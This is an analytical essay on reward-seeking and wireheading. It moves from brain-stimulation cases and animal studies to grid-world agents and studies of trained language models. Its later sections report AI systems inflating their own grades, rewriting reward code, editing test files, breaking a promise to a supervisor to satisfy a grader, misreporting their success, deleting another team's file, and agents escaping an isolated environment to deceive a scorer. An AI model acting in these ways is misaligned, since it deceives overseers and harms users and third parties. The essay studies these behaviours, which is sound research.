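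A patient whom Heath called B-19 pressed his button about 1,500 times in a three-hour session. He reported pleasure and warmth, and protested when the staff disconnected him. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* reports that he was 24 and in police custody when he agreed to take part. It is doubtful how freely anyone in that position could consent, or tell a doctor that the treatment was not enjoyable. Heath limited his time with the device, so the case does not show whether the patient would have neglected his health with unlimited access.

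A later case does show neglect. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus that gave her erotic sensations when she turned it on. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the report at length. At the worst stage, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial, and often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. In the two years before the report, she also had frequent attacks of anxiety and became almost completely inactive.

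At times she begged for help in limiting her access, but after each short break she demanded the stimulator back. When she asked for help, she resembled Frankfurt's unwilling addict. Her other concerns were strong enough to make her ask for limits, but not to stop her using the device when she could reach it. Portenoy and his colleagues concluded that the case established the potential for addiction to deep brain stimulation. A single case cannot show how common such addiction would be.

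### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes between "liking" something, which means enjoying it, and "wanting" it, which means feeling driven to get it. The two usually go together, but they depend on partly separate processes in the brain. The subjects in these cases may therefore have felt driven to seek stimulation without feeling the overwhelming pleasure that people often assume they were pursuing.

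Researchers estimate how much a rat likes a taste by squirting food into its mouth and watching its reactions. People show similar reactions, such as licking their lips after something sweet and wiping their mouth after something bitter. Macmillan's *12-6 Reward*, a textbook section that draws on Berridge's work, describes rats that stopped wanting food and refused to eat after damage to the brain pathway that carries dopamine. They still reacted as though they liked food when it reached their mouths.

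A rat with an electrode in the lateral hypothalamus often eats heartily while the current is on. Berridge found that the rat's reactions to tastes showed no sign of extra enjoyment, so the current apparently increased only how much it wanted the food.

An animal or person who presses compulsively is therefore not necessarily maximising pleasure. The man with narcolepsy pressed most often for a feeling that left him frustrated, and the woman's stimulation brought anxiety as well as erotic sensations. *On the neural computation of utility* also describes a powerful aftereffect, in which one stimulation increases the effort an animal will make to get another. This could help explain why a rat stays at the lever when food is nearby, even if it doesn't enjoy the current more than a meal.

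The distinction affects the verdicts of the philosophers discussed earlier. A prudential hedonist who accepts trading health for lasting pleasure would still call the trade a mistake if the stimulation brought mostly craving. The distinction also complicates the comparison with the satisfaction register. If an electrode acts mainly on wanting, the subject has strengthened its own tendency to press the lever rather than raised a measure of how satisfied it is. This is closer to Turner's account of what reward does during training.

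### Comparing animals with a signal-maximising agent

The restraint that rats show is only weak evidence that an agent whose only final goal is a high reading would show restraint too. Rats that keep eating when stimulation takes more work to get have a separate drive to eat, which the agent would lack. The experiments are better evidence about agents with several goals, because they show that other needs can limit the pursuit of a strong reward in some conditions but not in others.

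The starving rats are just as poor a guide to how a signal-maximising agent would treat its body. Death ended their stimulation, so a far-sighted agent trying to get as much stimulation as possible would have avoided starving. The rats' behaviour fits an animal that responds to the strongest immediate reward and cannot foresee the next few days.

Another difference is that an electrode gives an animal access to only a small part of its reward system, while the rest goes on producing hunger, thirst and fatigue. Olds estimated that a current of 50 microamperes affected a region only about a millimetre across, and his results suggest that different regions serve different drives. At one site, a rat pressed three times as often when hungry as when full, at least at a low current. At another, a castrated rat stopped pressing as its hormone levels fell, and started again after an injection of testosterone.

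Rats cannot directly control those other signals, so we do not know what they would do if they could turn off hunger by pressing a lever. The woman with the thalamic electrode understood her device well enough to tamper with it, but she could not use it to remove her anxiety or her wish to be free of the device. An artificial agent with write access to its memory might be able to change its satisfaction reading, its health gauge and the rule that combines them.

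## Whether artificial learners keep several needs in balance

Metoyer's simulated agents could turn off all their needs with one action, which the rats could not do. The experiment tested whether a limit on the total reward for meeting needs would keep the agents working on a task. The limit removed the incentive to abandon the task, but most of the agents still failed to learn it.

### Three needs and a reset button

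The agents trained in two small grid worlds. In DoorKey, an agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. The agent receives a reward of up to 1 for finishing, with less for slower runs, and nothing if it runs out of time. A typical shortest route through DoorKey takes 17 steps and gives a reward of about 0.98.

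Each agent also has needs to explore, to grasp things and to open things. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows slightly at every step, up to a maximum of 1. Seeing a new view lowers the need to explore by 0.1, while picking up an object or opening a door reduces the matching need to zero or nearly zero. The agent's drive is the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it starts at 0.75. As in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, the reward for each step is the amount by which the drive falls.

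If we ignore the growth during that step, a new view at the start gives a reward of 0.5² − 0.4² = 0.09, and picking up the key gives 0.25. In some runs, Metoyer also turned a spare action into the reset button, which gave a reward of 0.75 if the agent pressed it on the first step.

### Why relief can never pay more than 0.75

The limit follows from the same cancellation as in Keramati and Gutkin's proof. The rewards from needs add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, and the drive can never be negative, so the total is at most 0.75. Discounting cannot raise this limit. Neither can the button, because it only sets the next drive to zero, a value the drive could have anyway.

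Suppose an agent presses the button on its first step and receives a reward of 0.75, and its needs then grow by 1/160 per step. Ten steps later, each need is 0.0625 and the drive is about 0.012. The agent has lost 0.012 in reward over those ten steps, and a second press recovers exactly that amount. Each later press also recovers only the reward lost since the previous press.

An agent that never finishes the task can therefore earn at most 0.75, while the best routes that Metoyer found through the sampled DoorKey layouts all yielded at least 1.46 after discounting. On these routes, the agent pressed the button at the start and sometimes again just before the goal, but the presses added little. In a simplified grid, the button added only 0.012 or 0.048 to what the best plan earned, depending on how fast the needs grew, because picking up the key and opening the door relieve needs anyway.

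### What the agents learned

The agents learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that scores each action by how much better it turned out than expected. In some settings, Metoyer also normalised these scores, rescaling them to a common spread within each small batch of experience. Each setting had 20 runs of two million steps with different random seeds. A run counted as solving the task if the agent finished at least 90 per cent of its episodes near the end of training.

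| Task | Growth of needs per step | Normalised | Solved with the button | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | yes | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | no | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | yes | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | no | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | yes | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In DoorKey, 2 of 80 runs solved the task with the button, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

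The failed agents chose among their seven actions almost at random and did not press the button compulsively. A random agent would press it on 14 per cent of steps, and the typical DoorKey agent pressed it on 6 to 27 per cent, depending on the setting. Agents picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents, their needs stayed low throughout, and they collected 93 to 96 per cent of the maximum reward available from relief. Metoyer therefore prefers to say that PPO failed to learn the task rather than that it learned to tamper.

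The need signal helped as long as the agents could not reset it. With normalisation, agents that received only the reward for finishing DoorKey solved it in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the need signal raised this to 20, but adding both the signal and the button that reset it lowered it to 1.

### A failure of learning

An agent can neglect its task because its goal is flawed and neglecting the task earns the most reward, as with the tile in Majha and colleagues' grids. It can also neglect the task because learning failed, meaning that doing the task would earn the most reward but training did not find a plan that does it.

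Metoyer's main result is a failure of learning, because an agent that had learned DoorKey without the button could have behaved the same way with the button present and never pressed it. In the settings where every run succeeded, agents without the button earned between 0.56 and 0.74 from their needs, on top of the reward for finishing. Agents with the button earned about as much from their needs but almost never got the reward for finishing.

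In one comparison in the same study, the agents did well by the reward they had, but in a way that looks like a failure of the goal. Metoyer replaced the need signal with a fixed bonus given every time an event such as picking up the key occurred. In all 20 runs, the agents learned to pick up the key over and over, about 297 times per episode, and collected about 77 in bonuses. Finishing quickly would have earned them at most 1 plus a few bonuses.

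An agent that is better at finding high-scoring plans will exploit an unlimited bonus more thoroughly, but if relief is limited, it should find the route that finishes the task. The result supports the claim that limits reduce the incentive to abandon other goals, but it also shows that a limit is not enough to make an ordinary learning algorithm do the task. Nobody yet knows how much better the algorithm would have to be, because Metoyer tested only PPO, with almost the same settings throughout.

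### Why the button got in the way

Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. An agent acting at random presses the button about 91 times in a full episode of DoorKey, which is enough to keep its needs low and collect most of the available relief. The need signal then mainly trains the agent to time its presses. The reward for reaching the goal is rare, and the frequent small rewards for relief may outweigh it when PPO compares the actions in a batch.

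The button also shrinks the intermediate rewards that guide the agent to the goal. If frequent presses keep the grasp need at about 0.1, picking up the key gives a reward of 0.01 instead of 0.25. But the loss of this guidance cannot be the whole explanation, since agents with no need signal solved the task in 11 of 20 runs.

The training logs fit the idea that the agents never learned the task, rather than learning it and then giving it up. All but one of the 80 DoorKey agents with the button reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 30,000 steps. Of the 77 that reached it but eventually failed, only 7 had partly learned the task before getting worse.

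Metoyer says the closest parallel is a 2026 study by Ömer Veysel Çağatan and Xuandong Zhao of language-model agents in text versions of well-known safety tests. Reinforcement learning locked the agents into locally rewarding strategies before they discovered safer ones, and encouraging more varied behaviour did not fix the problem. In one task, however, the exploit also earned more reward, so the failure there came at least partly from the goal.

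### Charging for the button

A small charge for each press was enough to restore learning in DoorKey.

| Cost per press | Runs that solved DoorKey | Typical share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

Metoyer had predicted that only 3 runs would succeed with a penalty of 0.1 per press. More did, plausibly because a random agent's 91 presses would incur a total penalty of about 9 per episode, twelve times the maximum reward from relief. Early in training, the agent therefore has a strong reason to stop pressing indiscriminately. The agents did learn more slowly than those without a button, and 7 of the 20 still pressed it at least once per episode.

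### How far the result goes

The proof holds whatever the agents do, but the experimental findings are more fragile. They come from a single-author preprint and cover two small grids. The button was always within reach, which may not be true of a real system's reward channel. Metoyer recorded predictions before each main round of experiments, though readers cannot check the timing. The results did not support 9 of the 23 hypotheses.

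Metoyer compared the best routes with the 0.75 limit only after the experiments. The comparison used full knowledge of each layout, while the agents saw only nearby squares. This difference matters less because agents with the same limited view solved the task when there was no button.

The experiment also provides little evidence about whether an agent would sacrifice its health. In these grids, an agent that ignores its needs loses reward but suffers no damage, so the needs are only readings. Testing this would require an experiment in which pressing the button hid real harm to the agent's ability to act.

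### Relieving one need and neglecting the rest

Some agents failed to balance their needs even without the button. In DoorKey with normalisation, they learned to drop the key and pick it up again, since each pick-up relieved the need to grasp. None of the 20 runs ended this way when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30.

This strategy did badly on the agents' own reward. At a growth rate of 1/20, it kept the need to grasp between 0.10 and 0.33 on average, while the other two needs rose almost to 1. The agents' needs reduced their reward by between 1.27 and 1.54 per episode. By then, opening the door would have given a reward of about 1, a hundred times as much as relieving a grasp need of 0.1. Squaring the needs is meant to draw an agent towards the most neglected one, but this works only if the agent has learned how to relieve that need.

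Metoyer had expected the habit to appear in KeyCorridor too. Agents there picked up the key repeatedly early in training, but almost all stopped, and every run solved the task. The habit also disappeared from DoorKey without normalisation. A formula for how tempting the habit would be did not predict how often it appeared, so the habit seems to depend on details of the task and the algorithm more than on the reward alone.

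### Tests of balance in grid worlds

*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) offers a more direct test of whether agents can balance their needs. It describes eight main grid environments that extend an earlier set of safety tests from Google DeepMind. In one, the agent has to eat and drink, with separate penalties for too little and too much of each. Another adds gold coins, which the agent can collect without limit, and a third adds silver, so the agent has to divide its effort between two unlimited goals as well as meet its bodily needs.

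Other environments include dangerous squares, predators, or food that grows back more slowly as it becomes scarce. Another score rewards an agent for letting another agent reach the food. The program records each score separately, so the results show when an agent is starving even if it has collected a lot of gold. Agents train on one set of layouts and are tested on another, which makes it harder to succeed by memorising a map.

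Pihlakas argues that exploiting the scoring system should be impossible in these environments because excess in one dimension does not make up for a deficit in another. But the agents that kept dropping the key suggest that a learner may neglect a need even when designers make sure that doing so does not improve its score.

### Language models with two targets

Language models can read an instruction to keep two things in balance, which might help them do better. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this with four text-only tasks. It ran two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, for ten trials each of 100 steps. At every step, the model received the rules, the complete history and its latest scores, then replied with one or two numbers. The models received no further training, so they could learn only from what they read.

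| Task | What good play requires | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one level near its target | add about 1 unit per step, on average, to offset random losses | largely succeeded |
| Keep two independent levels near their targets | do the same for both | often drove one far too high, and sometimes neglected one |
| Build up two totals with diminishing returns | divide 10 units per step between them | often put everything into one |
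| Harvest a resource that grows back | leave enough each time for it to recover | one model took too little and the other too much |

The scoring strongly favoured balance. In the tasks with target levels, a model gained 1 point for each unit it added, but when a level was more than 10 units off target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of the gap. If the model adds 5 units at each step, the level rises by about 4 per step after random losses. After ten steps the level is about 40 above target, and the model loses about 400 points per step while gaining 5.

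In the task with diminishing returns, dividing the units so that both totals are equal earns about 337 points over 100 steps. Putting every unit into the smaller total earns about 232, and the penalty for imbalance on the last step alone is 494. Pihlakas and Kuriakose never showed the models a combined score, so the models had to weigh the separate numbers, but with differences this large there is little doubt about which strategy is better.

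The failures therefore did not come from a scoring rule that rewarded excess. In many trials, a model played sensibly for tens of steps before it went wrong, and in some it played well to the end. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta also report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that a model usually did not recover after going wrong. They call the failures frequent but do not give a rate in their summary.

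The researchers relied mainly on reading individual logs, because averages can hide imbalance within a trial. If half the trials maximise one quantity and half maximise the other, the average looks balanced. This is a good reason to read each log, but the findings depend more on the readers' judgement because they did not use an automatic test for each kind of failure.

Pihlakas and colleagues could not explain why the models went wrong after a good start, when they were still far from the limit on how much text they could take in. They suggest several possibilities:

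- A model may copy the pattern of its recent actions instead of responding to the present state.
- It may fall back on maximising a single quantity when it is confused, perhaps because its training simply added up different rewards.
- Long, repetitive tasks may shift its internal state in a way that resembles stress or boredom.

Difficulty with waiting might also contribute. The models could raise a level but not lower it, so to correct an overshoot they had to add nothing until random losses brought the level down. Yet both models could wait when they had only one level to control. In the task with diminishing returns, an explicit hint to balance the two totals helped a great deal, although some failures still occurred.

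Copying earlier moves would explain some of the "runaway optimiser" behaviour without the models having a goal of getting as much as possible of one thing. A model that has written 5, 6 and 7 may write 8 next because the series is rising, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose accept that their cases of unlimited maximisation could be a form of self-imitation. Running the tasks without the history of earlier moves would help to separate these explanations. The rules and the current state are enough to play well, so a model that merely copies itself should improve without the history, while a model that tends to maximise should still overshoot.

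## Whether trained language models pursue reward

Pihlakas and Kuriakose gave their language models instructions but no rewards, so we can infer little from the models' failures about how reinforcement learning affects a model's goals. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, a grader scores the model's answers and high-scoring answers become more likely. Several recent studies test whether models then start to pursue the grader's score and whether they will break other commitments to get it.

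### When full marks are always available

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, begin with a short proof. Suppose each step pays a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent always has an action that sets its reward to 1. Ordinary work pays at most r on average, and r is below 1. The lemma states that an agent maximising its discounted reward always does better by setting the signal than by working:

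value of setting the signal − value of working ≥ 1 − r

An agent that sets the signal at every step collects

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

No plan can earn more than this, because no step pays more than 1. An agent that works now gets at most r for this step. Even if it makes the best possible choices afterwards, the rest of its future is worth at most γ / (1 − γ), so its total is at most

r + γ / (1 − γ)

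Since 1 / (1 − γ) equals 1 + γ / (1 − γ), the two totals differ by at least 1 − r, which is positive. If r is 0.6 and γ is 0.9, setting the signal is worth 10 and working first is worth at most 9.6.

The gap is at least 0.4 however patient the agent is. Patience mattered a great deal for the machine that had to service its body, which might lose access to its register if its bearings wore out. The lemma assumes that the override is available in every state, so the agent cannot lose it through neglect. It therefore shows that working is worse for the agent than using a free and permanent override, but not what an agent would do to keep an override it could lose.

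### Models that grade their own work

Africa and Ting then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. They compared three training conditions:

- **Control.** The reward is an outside score for the answer.
- **Honest.** The model also gives its answer a grade from 0 to 1, but the reward is still the outside score.
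- **Selfgrade.** The model's own grade is the reward.

The models received the same grading instructions in the Honest and Selfgrade conditions, so a difference in results should come from the link between grade and reward. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation, the average self-assigned grade minus the average accuracy.

| Task | Inflation when the grade was the reward | Inflation when the reward ignored the grade |
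|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | about 0.92 | about 0.55 |
| Sentiment | about 0.20 | near zero or negative |

On summarisation, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. The link between grade and reward accounts for about 0.37 of the 0.92. Africa and Ting attribute the rest to overconfidence, but strict scoring may also contribute, because the outside score measured how closely the wording matched a reference summary, and a good summary in different words could score badly.

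They suggest that inflation was worse on summarisation because honest work on an ambiguous task seems less likely to earn a high reward. A simpler possibility is that higher accuracy on the other task left less room for inflation. No grade can exceed 1, so inflation cannot exceed 1 minus the accuracy. A model that judges 80 per cent of reviews correctly and always gives itself full marks has an inflation of only 0.20.

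Mistral still got 75 per cent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting take this as a sign that wireheading and learning a task can go together, and suggest that capable models may treat them as two sources of reward. But in the Selfgrade condition, a correct answer earned nothing extra. The training method offers another explanation, because the size and direction of each update depend on

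reward − recent average reward

Once nearly every grade is close to 1, this difference is close to zero and training hardly changes the model. If Mistral could already do single-digit sums, training after that point was unlikely to remove the ability.

The same formula can produce grade inflation in a model that does not pursue reward. If the recent average is 0.6, training makes a grade of 0.9 more likely and a grade of 0.4 less likely, whether or not the model represents its grade as its reward. Turner's account of training would predict this. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether the model pursues reward, though it is good evidence that a grade stops being informative when the model's reward depends on it.

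In an earlier study, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that could be gamed in increasingly serious ways, starting with flattery of a user's opinions. In a small share of later trials, a model rewrote the code that calculated its reward, although training had never rewarded it for doing so. This function tampering shows that one kind of gaming can generalise to another. But the researchers designed the series to reward gaming, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training would have this effect.

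### Two copies with opposite beliefs

A model whose goal is to satisfy its users behaves the same as one whose goal is to satisfy its grader, as long as the grader rewards what users want. To distinguish the two goals, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader. The study was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

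The researchers trained models on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks that presented the grader's preferences as established facts. The documents described what people and graders preferred but showed no AI system acting on those preferences, so the models could not simply copy the behaviour. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been easier, but a model may disbelieve them or recognise a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that choice.

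One set of documents concerned two equivalent ways to build a list in the programming language Python, called comprehensions and for-loops. The researchers trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader preferred comprehensions and users preferred loops. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences reversed, then gave both copies the same coding tasks:

gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when users prefer them

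If the first copy used comprehensions in 80 per cent of its answers and the second in 30 per cent, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its users' preference would have a negative gap, and one that followed neither preference would have a gap of about zero.

The method requires a conflict between the grader and another party. In preliminary experiments, the researchers changed the models' beliefs about only one party at a time, and the models often inferred that the other parties agreed. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would endorse the law, and started using comprehensions.

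To check the method, the researchers trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, to please graders, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did. A change in the gap during training is therefore more informative than the size of the gap in a single model, which could also reflect how convincing each set of documents was.

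### Promises to a supervisor

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints (saved copies) from a reinforcement-learning run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew during the run, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The gaps between those three changed much less, so the models seem to have become more responsive to graders in particular rather than to authority in general. The grader's advantage clearly grew on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on some others.

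Coding style is a matter of taste, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, a model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping that promise and finishing the job. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the job by any means and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other had learned that the grader rewarded honesty and that the leadership wanted the job finished by any means.

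| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In a transcript the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated a broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that its work was usually graded on whether the tests passed, then made the promise and used the tool anyway. In a second task, which tempted the model to falsify a report, the late checkpoint was also much more sensitive than the early one to beliefs about the grader.

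The late checkpoint broke the promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it read any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing changed its behaviour little. The documents had a larger effect on the other copy, which mostly kept its promises once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though it also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the job finished.

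None of these checkpoints had received safety training, so the figures show what capability training alone can do, not how often a released model would break a promise. Safety training might give a model a commitment to honesty that holds even when the grader rewards something else. But it might only teach the model that graders reward honesty, and the model would then stay honest only while it believed this. Højmark and colleagues warn that ordinary tests may not distinguish these outcomes.

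The measure also doesn't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to another goal. A model with another goal might seek a high grade because it expects training to change that goal if it scores badly. It would then be seeking reward to protect its present goal, as one would expect from Omohundro and Bostrom's argument about goal-content integrity.

A further experiment could help separate these motives. Researchers could train one copy of a model to believe that its scores still affect its future, and another to believe that developers discard its scores and will never retrain it. The second copy should stop seeking the grader's approval if the model seeks approval only to protect another goal, but continue if it seeks approval for its own sake.

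### Whether learning to cheat makes models seek reward

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied Højmark and colleagues with two models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. Redwood had rewarded them for code that passed automated tests, without checking how it passed, and both learned to cheat by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues compared each model with its original version on short Python tasks, averaging the comprehension gap over the three parties that opposed the grader.

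| Model | Gap before training to cheat | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

If a model had learned only how to edit test files, its behaviour should not depend on whether the grader favoured comprehensions. The result therefore suggests that training had also taught the models something more general about satisfying graders, and it is stronger evidence of reward-seeking than the cheating itself.

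The effect was much weaker in Kimi, however, and its cheating version showed no clear increase on the task with the promise. The choice of model may matter a lot. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the open-model research group EleutherAI, reports that the GPT-OSS family generalises from cheating on coding problems much more readily than the Qwen 3 family. The rise from 33 to 86 points may therefore be larger than it would be in most models.

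The measure has other weaknesses. A model may recall an invented fact when asked directly but not use it in a complicated task, so a small gap does not prove that the model is indifferent to graders. Training on the documents may also change more than the intended belief. Højmark and colleagues examined only one long training run, using mostly short programming tasks, so other runs might give different results.

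### Evidence from models' reasoning

The checkpoints in the o3 run sometimes wrote about graders unprompted. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the earliest and latest checkpoints mentioned graders in about 30 per cent of transcripts and acted to suit them in about 40 per cent. In one example, a user asked for an odd number, but the model chose to satisfy the grader, which accompanying data showed rewarded even numbers.

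As Turner warned, a model that writes about reward may not want it for its own sake. A model can also respond to a grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite results from Anthropic that don't depend on what a model writes. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, a monitor of internal activity found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader, including some episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed a representation of the grader inside Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The model was apparently using information about its grader to earn reward, though this does not show that reward was its goal.

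### How often current models cheat

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it measures the share of runs on ordinary tasks in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the results ranged from 0.8 to 62.8 per cent.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
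|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so small differences in ranking mean little. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is much too large for this uncertainty to explain. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public tests itself, but Faisal notes that it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

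These rates do not measure reward-seeking, partly because the test counts several kinds of misconduct, including altering a scorer and crossing a boundary to finish a job. In one case, an agent that had to free space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using. It may have been trying to finish its task with too little regard for the damage, without considering a grader at all.

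A cheating rate also shows how a model behaves under one set of beliefs, while reward-seeking concerns how its behaviour changes when those beliefs change. Three invented models illustrate the difference:

| Model | Cheats when it thinks the grader rewards honest work | Cheats when it thinks the grader rewards only finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Habitual cheat | 60% | 60% |
| Honest worker | 2% | 2% |
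| Reward-seeker | 2% | 60% |

If all three suspect a safety company is checking for cheating, the reward-seeker gets the same low score as the honest worker. If they think only the result matters, it looks like the habitual cheat. The late o3 checkpoint could similarly have appeared mostly honest or mostly dishonest, depending on which documents it had read. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8 per cent is good news about its behaviour on these tasks, but it does not explain that behaviour.

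Researchers may also miss some cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) points out that human inspectors and language models used as judges can both be unreliable. It therefore places known loopholes in the tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This should make counts of cheating more accurate, but it would not show why the agent cheated.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misreported their success in around 2 per cent. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. It may have been pursuing the user's approval, or repeating a style of report that had earned high scores in training.

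Models often explain their exploits, but the explanations do not establish whether the models pursue reward. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with a function used for evaluation. Thaman found that 72 per cent of the cheating episodes included an explicit rationale, as quoted in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's overview *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). Thaman thinks this suggests that models often treat exploits as legitimate problem-solving. If so, many of them may be trying to do the task as they understand it.

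### What this means for the dispute over learned goals

The experiments with opposite beliefs are difficult to explain if training only strengthens particular habits. A model could learn to write loops because loops had earned rewards, but that habit would not lead it to change style after reading invented documents about the grader. The trend in the o3 run also fits the prediction that reward-seeking becomes more common as training continues. These results support the claim by Turner's opponents that reinforcement learning can teach a model to use its beliefs about the grader when it decides what to do, and that more training can strengthen this tendency.

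This result does not show that models usually become signal-maximising agents. The late checkpoint's rate of 87 per cent is above the 70 per cent threshold in Turner's standard for being proved wrong, but it does not meet the full standard, because breaking the promise was also how the model finished the task, and the model did not try to change its recorded score. Africa and Ting's inflated grades and the rare tampering that Denison and colleagues found do not meet the standard either.

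An incident in July 2026 comes closer to the behaviour Turner described. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. They pursued the score at the expense of limits they should have respected. But one incident cannot show that they would do this across varied tasks, or that they wanted the score for its own sake.

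Byrnes partly exempts language models from his warning about ruthless agents, but the o3 results suggest that this exemption becomes harder to justify as reinforcement learning plays a larger part in training. The results also suggest that reward can override a commitment without becoming a model's only goal. The late checkpoint broke its promise when it predicted that the grader would approve, and a model could make that choice simply by giving more weight to approval than to keeping its word.

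A model's other commitments probably hold better when training has established them strongly, and when they lead the model to act well even if it believes that the grader wants something else. The experiments so far have tested this mainly with honesty. The language models had no bodies to maintain, and none of the studies tested whether they would accept lasting damage to themselves for a higher score.
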